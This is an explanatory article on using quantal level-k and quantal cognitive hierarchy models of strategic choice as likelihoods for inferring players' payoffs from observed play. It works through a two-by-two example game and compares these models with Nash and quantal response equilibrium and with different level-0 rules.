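# Quantal cognitive hierarchy and quantal level-k models as likelihoods for inferring rewards

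## Inferring what players want from how they play

Quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy models describe mathematically how people choose in games, which are situations where each person's outcome depends partly on what others do. Both models build on the observations that people think only a few steps ahead about one another and that they choose with noise, making mistakes that lose little payoff more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Given a game's payoffs, either model assigns a probability to every action.

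Economists built these models to predict choices from payoffs, but an analyst who has seen only the choices can also use them to work out which payoffs would have made those choices likely. This is called inverse reward learning. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) gives online auctions as a typical case. The records contain the bids but not what the goods were worth to the bidders, and without those values nobody can tell whether the auction was efficient or whether different rules would improve it.

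### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players move simultaneously. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome; it may be money, but it need not be. With two players, usually called Row and Column, a table holds the whole game. The running example is this one, with Row's payoff first in each cell and Column's second:

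| | Column picks L | Column picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks T** | θ, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Row picks B** | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |

Column gets 3 for L and 1 for R, whatever Row does. Row gets θ for T if Column picks L, 2 for B if Column picks R, and nothing otherwise. The analyst knows every payoff except θ and wants to infer it from how people play. Suppose that many people play this game once each, and that those in Row's position pick T 73% of the time.

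A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, such as 0.73 to T and 0.27 to B. It can describe one person who randomises or a population in which 73% of people pick T. An expected payoff weights each possible payoff by its probability. If Row believes that Column will pick L with probability q, then T has an expected payoff of qθ and B has one of 2(1 − q). A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other players do. If θ = 1 and Row thinks L and R are equally likely, Row should pick B, which has an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 for T. If Row instead thinks L has an 80% chance, Row should pick T, which has an expected payoff of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for B.

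A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. In the example game, L gives Column a higher payoff than R in every case, so Column picks L for certain. Row then gets θ from T and 0 from B, so Row picks T for certain if θ is positive and B for certain if θ is negative. Row is indifferent only at θ = 0, where any mix of T and B is part of an equilibrium.

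### Likelihood, and a person choosing alone

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that a model gives to the observed data under those values. If a model gives T probability p, and 100 people choose independently, the probability of a particular sequence with 73 T's and 27 B's is p⁷³(1 − p)²⁷. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values that maximize this probability. Here the maximum is at p = 0.73. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, prefer likelihood to counting correct guesses because likelihood takes account of the whole predicted distribution and is highest when the prediction equals the observed frequencies.

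To learn about payoffs, the analyst needs a rule that turns θ into p. For one decision-maker such a rule has existed for half a century. Imagine that there is no Column, and that a person simply chooses between T, worth θ for certain, and B, worth 2 for certain. If people maximised exactly and the analyst saw everything they cared about, all of them would pick T when θ is above 2 and none would when it is below. A split of 73 to 27 could then happen only at the knife-edge θ = 2. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of this kind of inference in economics and machine learning, describe the standard way out. Each person also responds to something that the analyst cannot see, which the model represents as a random amount added to the value of each option. The person still takes the better option, but from outside the choice looks random.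 If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities take the logit form:

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b)), with the sum over all available actions b.

Here u(a) is the payoff from action a, and λ (lambda), the precision, measures how strongly choice depends on payoff differences. At λ = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as λ goes to infinity the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Game theorists call the same rule logit or quantal response and usually interpret the randomness as error. Wright and Leyton-Brown call these "cost-proportional errors" because people choose worse options less often. The two interpretations differ on whether the person choosing B has made a mistake, but the probability of the data is the same under both.

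We can invert the rule to find θ, because the log-odds of T against B equal λ(θ − 2). With 73% choosing T, the log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. If λ is 1, then θ is about 3.

That answer depends on the payoff of B and the value of λ, neither of which came from the choices. The log-odds depend only on the difference between the two payoffs, so adding ten to both would leave behaviour unchanged. The analyst could determine the level of θ only by already knowing that B is worth 2. The payoff difference is also multiplied by λ, and the choices reveal only the product. Had λ been 2, the same 73% would have implied a θ of about 2.5. The value of λ also depends on the unit of payoff. A precision of 0.02 for payoffs in cents is a precision of 2 for the same payoffs in dollars, which is why Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all their experiments to expected cents before fitting any models.

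The method depends on noise in players' choices. A perfect maximiser picks T every time whether θ is 2.1 or 200, so its choices reveal only the ranking of the options, not the distance between them. A logit chooser with λ = 1 picks T about 52% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games: The Blessing of Bounded Rationality* (2022) takes its subtitle from this effect, and studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

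Single-agent inference of this sort now works at large scale. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a 360-million-parameter preference function over travel routes. Recommendations based on that function improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### What a second player adds

Put Column back, and T is no longer worth θ for certain. It is worth θ only if Column picks L. With logit noise, Row's choices now satisfy

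ln(P(T)/P(B)) = λ[qθ − 2(1 − q)],

where q is the probability that Row attaches to L. The analyst can measure the left-hand side and wants θ, but q is in Row's head. A Row player who prizes θ highly and doubts that Column will pick L can behave exactly like one who cares little for θ and feels sure of Column. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, use an equation of the same form for two-by-two games in general, with the player's subjective belief about the opponent as the weight on each payoff. In their experiment the beliefs could not come from experience. Each of 4,900 participants played 20 different games, with a new partner each time and no feedback in between, so any expectation about the other player had to come from thinking about the game.

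Beliefs also complicate inference in the single-agent case when outcomes are uncertain, because either the payoffs or the beliefs have to come from somewhere other than the choices. Rawat and Rust describe the usual remedy, which economists call rational expectations. It assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which are measured from data. If the payoffs are known, researchers can sometimes infer the beliefs instead. In work on professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the researchers took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and used the direction of serves to infer what servers believed about their chances.

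In a game, the row player is uncertain about what another person will do, and that person may be reasoning about the row player at the same moment. The analyst therefore needs a theory of what players expect of one another to infer their payoffs. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) treats the choice of that theory as a central difficulty.

### Why exact Nash equilibrium makes a poor likelihood

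Nash equilibrium was the default theory for a long time. It assumes, as Zhu and colleagues put it, that players' beliefs about one another are mutually consistent and that everyone best responds to those beliefs. In the example game, this means that Column picks L and Row knows it, so q = 1.

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the observed choices, so one choice with probability zero makes it zero. For any positive θ, equilibrium gives B probability zero, but 27% of players picked B, so every positive θ is ruled out. The players who picked T rule out every negative θ in the same way. That leaves θ = 0, where any mix of T and B is an equilibrium, so 73% choosing T fits no better than 5% would. The estimate is therefore that T is worth nothing to the players, even though most of them chose it. If even one Column player picks R, θ = 0 is ruled out too and there is no estimate.

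The example is contrived, but the failure is common in experiments. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published experiments, with 142 games and 13,863 observed choices. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to some action that at least one participant took. Nash equilibrium also does poorly when models are scored by squared error, which doesn't rule out a model for giving probability zero to an observed action. Zhu and colleagues used this measure on 93,460 choices in 2,416 games, and found that Nash equilibrium's improvement over random guessing was 22% of that of a neural network trained on the same data.

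An obvious fix is to assume that with some probability ε each player ignores the game and picks an action at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this so that Nash equilibrium could get a usable score. The fix works adequately for prediction but is nearly useless for recovering payoffs, because the random picks are equally frequent however much a player loses by making a mistake. In the example game, ε = 0.54 reproduces the 73% exactly whether θ is 0.01 or 1,000.

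Many games also have more than one equilibrium. If Column had the same payoffs as Row in the example, with θ positive, the two players would want to coordinate. In one equilibrium they would play T and L, in another they would play B and R, and in a third each would randomise, with Row picking T with probability 2/(θ + 2). A single value of θ therefore gives three different probabilities for T, and the likelihood is undefined without a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown avoided choosing a rule by reporting the best, worst and average score over all the equilibria. They note that the best score cannot be achieved in practice, because finding it requires looking at the choices being predicted.

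Mixed equilibrium is an even bigger problem for inverse reward learning, because raising one of a player's own payoffs doesn't change that player's equilibrium mix. Each player randomises so as to leave the other indifferent, so Column's payoffs determine Row's frequencies. Real players don't behave like this when they first meet a game. Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), tested matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They made one of Row's payoffs for choosing Top much larger than the rest. In equilibrium Row would still choose Top half the time, but 96% of Row players chose it. When the large payoff was at Bottom, 92% chose Bottom.

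An analyst who assumes equilibrium discards this signal. In Noti's derivation of the Nash estimate, the formula for Row's missing payoff comes from Row's indifference between the two actions. With the payoffs of the example game, the formula is θ = 2(1 − q)/q, where q is now the observed frequency of Column picking L, so the estimate does not depend on how often Row picked T.

Equilibrium predicts play somewhat better once players have had practice. Leng, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, had students in Beijing play Goeree and Holt's games for 50 rounds, and the students could see the history of play. In the version with the large payoff at Top, Row players came within three percentage points of the equilibrium mix on average. Column players remained further from it, though they mostly moved towards it over time. The case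 against Nash is therefore strongest when players first encounter a game, which is also the setting that models of limited reasoning suit best.

Even when players have had long practice, assuming exact equilibrium is a poor way to infer payoffs. Noti used data from 108 experimental sessions in which people played one of twelve two-by-two games for 200 rounds. She hid each game's eight payoffs one at a time, estimated the hidden payoff from the observed frequencies of play, and compared the estimate with the true value. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 22. Assuming Nash equilibrium gave a root mean squared error of 3.41, the worst of the six methods she compared. The other five, which all allow for imperfect play in some way, had errors between 2.32 and 2.82. The Nash estimate fell within 3 points of the truth 69% of the time, against 81 to 85% for the others. This improvement is real but modest,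 and none of the five methods was a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model.

Without the assumption of exact equilibrium, the example game gives one equation in q and θ, which is qθ − 2(1 − q) = 0.99 when λ = 1 and 73% of Row players pick T. The equation gives one value of θ if Row thinks Column is equally likely to pick L or R, and another if Row has noticed that L always pays Column more. Quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy models derive Row's belief q from the number of steps of reasoning Row does, so the θ inferred from the 73% depends on that number.

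## How logit noise and reasoning depth combine into one model

Quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy models have two parts. The first turns a player's belief about the other player into a probability for each action, and the second derives that belief from the player's level. Fixing the unknown payoff at θ = 3 in the example game makes each part's contribution easier to see. If Row expects Column to pick L with probability q, T has an expected payoff advantage of 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2.

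### Noisy response to a belief

Write s for the mixed strategy that a player expects from the opponent, and u(a, s) for the expected payoff of action a against it. The logit quantal response to s is the mixed strategy

QBR(s; λ)(a) = exp[λ·u(a, s)] / Σ exp[λ·u(b, s)], with the sum over all the player's actions b.

This is the same rule as for a person choosing alone, except that the payoff is expected rather than certain. For Row, it reduces to P(T) = 1/(1 + exp[−λ(5q − 2)]). Each increase of 1/λ in T's expected payoff advantage over B multiplies the odds of T against B by e, or about 2.7.

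Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated λ = 0.20 for their recommended model, with payoffs in expected cents. The calculations below use λ = 1, which is the same precision if one unit of payoff in the example game is worth five cents.

λ depends on the unit of payoff because the logit formula is sensitive to the scale of payoffs. In standard utility theory, doubling all of a person's payoffs describes the same preferences, but in the logit formula it makes choices less noisy if λ stays fixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that the formula makes sense if people play differently when the stakes are larger.

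Predictions also depend on how the analyst lists the actions. Suppose Row has a second button that does exactly what B does. If Row thinks L and R are equally likely, the probability of T falls from 0.62 to 0.45. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) duplicated one of each player's actions in a matching pennies game, and 78% of Row players chose the action that had no duplicate. An equilibrium model with logit noise, fitted to the same game, gave that action a probability of 51%, while a cognitive hierarchy model without logit noise gave it 73%. Anyone who infers payoffs with a logit model has to decide whether two similar options count as two or as one.

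### Reasoning in steps, without noise

Level-k models derive a player's beliefs from the player's level. They start with level-0 players, who do not reason about others and in the simplest version choose uniformly at random. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 play, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 play, and so on.

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 guesses average 50, so level-1 players guess about 33 and level-2 players about 22. Further steps lead towards the equilibrium, zero. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that group averages in experiments typically lie between 20 and 35.

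A level-k player thinks that everyone else is exactly one level lower. Camerer, Ho and Chong's cognitive hierarchy model replaces this belief with a mix of all lower levels. If f(h) is the proportion of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes that the proportion is

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h below k, and zero for h equal to k or higher.

The player knows the relative proportions of the lower levels but does not realise that anyone else reasons as far or further. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people overrate their own relative skill. If players recognised others at their own level, each level's behaviour would depend on itself, and the analyst would have to solve for a consistent answer at every step. Camerer and colleagues tried such a version on five data sets, and it fitted worse.

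They also argue that the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) should fall as k rises, because each further step of reasoning takes more working memory. If the ratio is proportional to 1/k, f is a Poisson distribution, f(k) = exp(−τ)·τᵏ/k!, where the single parameter τ (tau) is the average level. Estimating the frequencies of the levels separately, with seven parameters instead of one, improved the log-likelihood by less than 1% in four of the five data sets.

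In the example game, this model gives T a probability of 0.84 when τ = 1.12, which is Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate for the model with logit noise. A level-1 Row player expects L half of the time, so T is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1, and the player always picks T. A level-1 Column player always picks L, so higher-level Row players are more confident of L and also pick T. Only level-0 players pick B. They make up exp(−1.12), or 33%, of the population and pick B half of the time, so B has a probability of 0.16.

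Without logit noise, the model makes the same prediction whether θ is 2.1 or 200, as it would for a perfect maximiser choosing alone. The prediction changes only when θ crosses a threshold that changes some level's best response. Camerer and colleagues left logit noise out because it requires an extra parameter and improved the fit only a little in most of the games they had studied. That is reasonable when the payoffs are known, but the extra parameter is much more useful when the analyst is trying to infer them, because it makes the predicted choice probabilities vary with θ between thresholds too.

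Exact best responses can also leave a player's action undetermined. *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* (Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) studies an auction in which each of two bidders sees a number from 0 to 10. The object is worth the larger of the two numbers to both, and the winner pays the loser's bid. In the noiseless level-k model, a level-2 bidder who has seen a 10 does equally well with any bid from 9.10 up to the limit of a million. If this bidder allows for noise in the rival's bidding, a very high bid risks overpaying, so these bids are no longer equally good.

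### Quantal level-k

Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, put logit noise and levels together. Wright and Leyton-Brown, who named the result quantal level-k, write it with three levels. Let π with a subscript stand for the mixed strategy of a player at that level:

- π₀ is uniform over the player's actions.
- π₁ = QBR(π₀; λ₁).
- π₁₍₂₎ = QBR(π₀; λ₁₍₂₎), which is what level-2 players expect level-1 players to do.
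- π₂ = QBR(π₁₍₂₎; λ₂).

The strategy inside each bracket is always the opponent's. If α₁ and α₂ are the proportions of level-1 and level-2 players, the probability of an action in the whole population is

P(a) = (1 − α₁ − α₂)·π₀(a) + α₁·π₁(a) + α₂·π₂(a).

The model's five parameters are two proportions and three precisions. It includes the third precision, λ₁₍₂₎, because level-2 players know that level-1 players make mistakes but may misjudge how many.

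In the first case, they are right and all three precisions are 1. The steps for the example game with θ = 3 are as follows.

1. At level 0, both players pick each action with probability 0.50.
2. A level-1 Row player expects L with probability 0.50. T is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1, so P(T) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62.
3. A level-1 Column player gets 3 from L and 1 from R whatever Row does, so P(L) = 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.
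4. A level-2 Row player expects L with probability 0.88. T is worth 2.64 and B is worth 0.24, so P(T) = 1/(1 + exp(−2.40)) = 0.92.

The level-1 and level-2 Row players have the same payoffs and the same precision, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.92 comes entirely from what they expect Column to do.

Suppose instead that level-2 Row players underrate level-1 Column players and think that their precision is 0.43. They then expect L with probability 0.70, not 0.88, and pick T with probability 0.82. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a misjudgement of this kind when they fitted the model to their pooled data. The median estimate of level-1 players' precision was 0.16, but the precision that level-2 players attributed to them was only 0.05. (Level-2 players' own precision was 0.56.)

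Taken literally, these estimates mean that people who reason two steps greatly exaggerate the mistakes of people who reason one step. Wright and Leyton-Brown consider this possible, since two-step reasoning is hard and may produce bad predictions about others. But a level-2 player who expects a mix of level-1 and level-0 players would also seem to expect very noisy opponents, and Stahl and Wilson preferred this reading of λ₁₍₂₎. If they are right, the parameter indirectly puts cognitive hierarchy beliefs into a level-k model.

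### Quantal cognitive hierarchy

Quantal cognitive hierarchy gives players those mixed beliefs directly. In its general form, which *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) sets out, the analyst specifies a precision, a distribution of levels and a rule for level-0 behaviour. Poisson-QCH, the version that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend, has one precision λ for everyone, a Poisson distribution with mean τ and a uniform level 0. It has two parameters, and the analyst computes its predictions in this order:

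- Set π₀ to be uniform for every player.
- For level k, starting with k = 1, average the opponent's strategies at all lower levels, weighting each by its share: s = [f(0)·π₀ + … + f(k − 1)·πₖ₋₁] / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)].
- Set πₖ = QBR(s; λ), and move on to the next level.
- Add up the levels to get the population's choices: P(a) = f(0)·π₀(a) + f(1)·π₁(a) + f(2)·π₂(a) + …

In the example game, levels 0 and 1 behave as they do in quantal level-k, because a level-1 player has only one lower level to think about. The models first differ at level 2. With τ = 1.12, f(1) is 1.12 times f(0), so a level-2 Row player believes that Column is level 0 with probability 1/2.12 = 0.47 and level 1 with probability 0.53. The player expects L with probability 0.47 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.88 = 0.70. T is worth 2.10 and B is worth 0.60, so P(T) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.51)) = 0.82.

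The table continues the calculation to higher levels. For comparison, it includes quantal level-k with the same Poisson shares and a single precision of 1.

| Level | Share of players | Row's belief in L, level-k | P(T), level-k | Row's belief in L, hierarchy | P(T), hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | none | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
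| 3 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 4 and above | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| All players | 1 | | 0.67 | | 0.65 |

Across all levels, Column players pick L 76% of the time in these calculations. In the cognitive hierarchy, Row's belief rises toward that figure as Row's level increases. Camerer, Ho and Chong call this property "increasingly rational expectations" and count it as an advantage of their model. A level-k Row player of level 2 or higher expects L 88% of the time, which is too high because she ignores the third of Column players who choose at random.

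The analyst compares the last row of the table with data. In the example, 73% of the population chose T, so under Poisson-QCH the likelihood of 100 Row players' choices at θ = 3 is 0.65⁷³ × 0.35²⁷. This likelihood also depends on λ and τ. Raising θ a little above 3 would bring the prediction closer to 73%. But level-0 players pick B half of the time regardless of their payoffs, so with τ = 1.12 the probability of T cannot exceed 0.84, however large θ becomes.

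The sum over levels has infinitely many terms, but only the first few carry much weight. *Non-strategic Econometrics* stops at level 3, and only about 3% of players are above that level when τ is 1.12. With a single Poisson parameter, the average level determines the share of level-0 players. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) weakens this link with a third parameter, a "spike" that adds extra players at level 0.

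Combining noise with levels in this way is common. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey count 61 papers that use level-k or cognitive hierarchy models, of which 37 include quantal response. They also combine logit noise with cognitive hierarchy beliefs themselves, and Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the resulting model is the same as Poisson-QCH.

### The choices that make up a model

Quantal level-k and Poisson-QCH differ in several design choices, but a modeller can make each one independently. Wright and Leyton-Brown built 29 models by varying these choices.

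The first modelling choice is whether players believe the others are all at one lower level or spread across all lower levels. Single-level beliefs can produce odd predictions when there is little noise. Camerer, Ho and Chong give the example of a market that people want to enter only if few enough others do. Level-1 players enter if demand is above half the number of players, level-2 players do the opposite, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels. Averaging over the levels gives an entry rate that jumps at one point, whereas real entry rates rise smoothly with demand. Beliefs spread across levels avoid the alternation because no player expects all the others to make the same choice.

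A modeller must also decide whether all levels share one precision. People who reason further may also make fewer mistakes, and the quantal level-k precision estimates of 0.16 for level 1 and 0.56 for level 2 are consistent with this. Giving each level its own precision adds one parameter for each level above level 1.

Allowing players to misjudge one another's precision adds parameters. With a top level of 3, quantal level-k then has nine: three proportions, three precisions, and three beliefs about precision (level 2's belief about level 1, level 3's belief about level 2, and level 3's belief about what level 2 believes about level 1). The corresponding cognitive hierarchy model has ten, because level-3 players also need their own belief about level 1. If beliefs are accurate, both models have six parameters, or four if all levels also share the same precision.

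Some level-k models go to the opposite extreme and assume that players expect no noise. These models add errors to each level's choices when fitting the data, but players at the next level respond as if those errors did not exist. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, designed an experiment to test this assumption. Each player picked one of ten boxes in a row and received the number of points in it, from 11 to 20. A player whose box was immediately to the left of the other player's received 20 more points. The box with 20 points was always on the far right. In the standard arrangement, 19 was next to it, but in an extreme version, 19 was at the far left.

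If level-0 players take the 20, a level-1 player picks the box next to it, a level-2 player picks the next one along, and so on. In the standard game 19 is the level-1 choice, but in the extreme version it is a level-9 choice. Hardly anyone should reach level 9, yet many people picked 19. Goeree and colleagues explain that choosing 19 gives up only one point compared with 20 and has some chance of winning the bonus if other people's choices are spread out. When they asked participants what they expected others to do, 87% of the reported beliefs in this set of games were spread over three to seven boxes, and none was concentrated on a single box.

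The experiment is good evidence that people expect dispersed behaviour, but weaker evidence about why. A level-1 player who thinks that others choose uniformly would also pick 19 in the extreme version, because it pays 21 on average and the box with 20 pays only 20. A cognitive hierarchy in which every level above 0 best-responds without error also produces spread-out beliefs. The results do count against a model in which players expect everyone else to make the same precise choice.

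The last choice is whether to estimate the share of each level separately or derive all the shares from one Poisson parameter. Poisson-QCH uses the option with fewer parameters for every choice except the first, where both kinds of belief require the same number. It has one precision, which players have accurate beliefs about, and one parameter that sets the shares of all the levels.

### Recursion and equilibrium

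Logit noise does not require levels. A quantal response equilibrium is a combination of mixed strategies in which each player's strategy is a quantal response to the strategies that the others actually use:

s₁ = QBR(s₂; λ) and s₂ = QBR(s₁; λ), for a game with two players.

Players make mistakes here, but each knows exactly how often the other makes each mistake. As λ goes to infinity, the mistakes vanish and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the example game, Column picks L with probability 0.88 regardless of what Row does, so Row's equilibrium probability of T is 0.92. This matches level 2 of quantal level-k and is well above the population-wide probability of 0.65 in Poisson-QCH.

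The two conditions depend on each other, so the analyst must find a pair of strategies that satisfies both, called a fixed point. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that at least one always exists, but there may be several. In the coordination version of the example game, where Column has the same payoffs as Row, the equilibrium probability of T must solve p = 1/(1 + exp[−λ(5p − 2)]). At λ = 1 there is one solution, p = 0.94. At λ = 2 there are three, at about 0.02, 0.33 and 0.997, so the same payoffs and precision are consistent with almost nobody choosing T and with almost everybody choosing it.

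To get a single prediction, Wright and Leyton-Brown follow the usual convention of starting at λ = 0, where everyone randomises uniformly, and tracing the solution continuously as λ rises. In this game the path leads to 0.997. The convention works as a rule for selecting an equilibrium, but the definition of the equilibrium doesn't require players to follow it.

Quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy models do not have this problem, because level-0 behavior is given and the logit formula computes exactly one mixed strategy for each higher level from the levels below it. In the coordination game with λ = 2, quantal level-k gives T probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.96 at levels 0, 1 and 2. Poisson-QCH likewise assigns one probability to each action for any θ, λ and τ, so its likelihood is always well defined. However, both models' predictions depend on the assumed level-0 behavior.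 If level-0 players mostly chose B and R, higher-level players could mostly choose them too.

Whether equilibrium or a cognitive hierarchy model is easier to compute depends on the game. Rogers and colleagues note that equilibrium becomes harder to find as the number of actions grows, while cognitive hierarchy models become harder to compute as the number of players grows, because each player has to consider every combination of the other players' levels.

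### Related models

Several other models combine noise with limited reasoning. Goeree and Holt proposed noisy introspection in *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004), for games that people play only once. A player thinks about what the other will do, what the other expects the player to do, and so on without limit, but each further layer of thought is noisier. In the version that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested, a player responds with precision λ and expects the opponent to respond with precision λ/t to play that has precision λ/t², and so on, with t greater than 1. The deepest layers are practically random, so they work like a level 0, and the model always gives one prediction. With λ = 1 and t = 2 in the example game, Row expects Column to have precision 0.5 and to pick L with probability 0.73, and so picks T with probability 0.84. Every Row player picks T with this same probability, since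 this version has no levels to distinguish them.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang reintroduced levels by holding the noise constant for some number of layers and then making it infinite. If the noise becomes infinite after two layers, the player responds noisily to a noisy response to random play, as a level-2 player does in quantal level-k with one shared precision. With no noise in the earlier layers, the model reduces to ordinary level-k. As the number of constant-noise layers grows without limit, the model approaches a quantal response equilibrium, provided the sequence of responses converges.

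Rogers and colleagues started instead from equilibrium. In their truncated quantal response equilibrium, players differ in precision, and each player is unaware of anyone whose precision exceeds a limit that depends on the player's own. One version has discrete types with precisions 0, λ, 2λ, 3λ and so on, and each type is aware only of the types below it. This is a quantal cognitive hierarchy in which players who reason further also respond more precisely. In the example game, level-1 players would still pick T with probability 0.62, but level-2 players, with a precision of 2, would pick it with probability 0.95 instead of 0.82. Rogers and colleagues proved that as λ grows without limit, this version's predictions converge to those of the noiseless cognitive hierarchy in almost all games. If players were also aware of others of their own type, the analyst would again have to solve for a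 fixed point.

The Quantal Hierarchy model, despite its name, is not a version of quantal cognitive hierarchy. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, derive it from the cost of processing information. Suppose that a player has default probabilities p(a), and that moving away from them takes effort. The player chooses new probabilities f(a) to maximise

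Σ f(a)·U(a) − (1/β)·Σ f(a)·log[f(a)/p(a)].

The first term is the expected payoff. The second penalizes the distance between the new probabilities and the defaults, and a larger β makes this penalty smaller. The solution is f(a) proportional to p(a)·exp[β·U(a)], which is the logit formula with λ = β if the defaults are uniform. So a player who weighs payoff against mental effort in this way would produce logit choices without making a mistake in the ordinary sense.

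Evans and Prokopenko then treat reasoning about others as a sequence of such decisions, with βγᵏ in place of β at depth k. If γ is below 1, deeper reasoning gets noisier until it has no effect, much as in noisy introspection. If γ = 1, players assume others have as much capacity as they do, and with uniform defaults the model becomes a form of quantal response equilibrium for games with successive moves. If β also goes to infinity, players reason perfectly backwards from the end of the game. On data from market entry, guessing, bargaining and other games, the model ranked ahead of quantal response equilibrium, level-k and cognitive hierarchy overall. But the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models tested had no logit noise, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the Quantal Hierarchy model predicts any better than Poisson-QCH.

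## What the lowest level is assumed to do

In quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy models, the level-0 rule sets the choice probabilities of level-0 players and is the starting point for the beliefs of all higher levels. In the example game with θ = 3, a level-1 Row player who expects uniform play picks T with probability 0.62. If level-0 Column players picked L 80% of the time, perhaps because L always gives them a higher payoff, the same Row player would pick T with probability 0.88.

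Nearly all researchers assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, which works for any game and requires no insight into it. But Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2019) that this assumption is often implausible. If an action always gives everyone very little, few people will choose it as often as other actions, and nobody will expect them to. Some researchers have therefore written level-0 rules for particular games, such as bidding one's true value in an auction, but these rules don't carry over to other games.

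Direct evidence about level-0 play is limited and conflicting. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe two experiments with guessing games. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman pushed people to choose quickly and then revise, took the early choices as level 0, and found them close to uniform. Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates send each other arguments for a choice, and the level-0 play they extracted from the messages was not uniform. They also found that higher-level players' beliefs about level-0 play were very similar to what level-0 players proposed. This supports using one rule both for level-0 behaviour and for other players' beliefs about it.

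### Simple rules based on payoffs

Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for a level-0 rule that would apply to any game. They began with six simple rules that each select one or more actions from the payoffs alone. The last column of this table shows the actions each rule selects for Row in the example game when θ is positive.

| Rule | Picks the action with | Row's action |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmax payoff | the highest best-case payoff | T if θ is above 2, B if below |
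| Maxmin payoff | the highest worst-case payoff | both, since each can pay 0 |
| Minimax regret | the smallest worst-case regret | T if θ is above 2, B if below |
| Maxmax fairness | the outcome where the players' payoffs are closest | T if θ is between 2 and 4, otherwise both |
| Maxmax welfare | the outcome with the highest total payoff | T |
| Max symmetric | the highest payoff if both players choose the same action | none, since the game is not symmetric |

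Regret is how much more a player could have earned by best responding to what the other player did.

A weighted sum combines the rules into choice probabilities. Let f(a) be 1 if rule f picks action a and 0 if it does not, let w_f be the rule's weight, and let w₀ be the weight left over for uniform noise. Then

π₀(a) = [w₀ + Σ w_f·f(a)] / Σ [w₀ + Σ w_f·f(b)], where the outer sum in the denominator runs over all actions b.

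Wright and Leyton-Brown set any rule that does not distinguish between the actions to zero before adding the rules up. In their example, a rule with weight 0.6 picks both of two actions, a rule with weight 0.3 picks only one of them, and noise has weight 0.1. The action that both rules pick has a probability of 0.59 if the first rule is kept and 0.80 if it is set to zero.

They tried every subset of the six rules as the level-0 part of Poisson-QCH, fitting the parameters on some games and testing the predictions on others. The best subset contained maxmax payoff, maxmin payoff, fairness and max symmetric, and they named the resulting model linear4. Adding the other two rules improved the fit to the training games but worsened predictions on new games, a sign of overfitting.

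Poisson-QCH predicted much better with Linear4 as its level-0 model than with uniform level-0 play. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models without logit noise improved even more, though Wright and Leyton-Brown had chosen Linear4's rules only for their effect on Poisson-QCH. Poisson-QCH still predicted best of the three, but by a smaller margin.

Fairness had by far the largest weight of the four rules, followed by maxmax payoff. Max symmetric had a small weight but was the most useful rule to add first, probably because it applied to more games. That partly reflects the sample, since 91 of the 142 games were symmetric. Uniform noise still had nearly half of the total weight.

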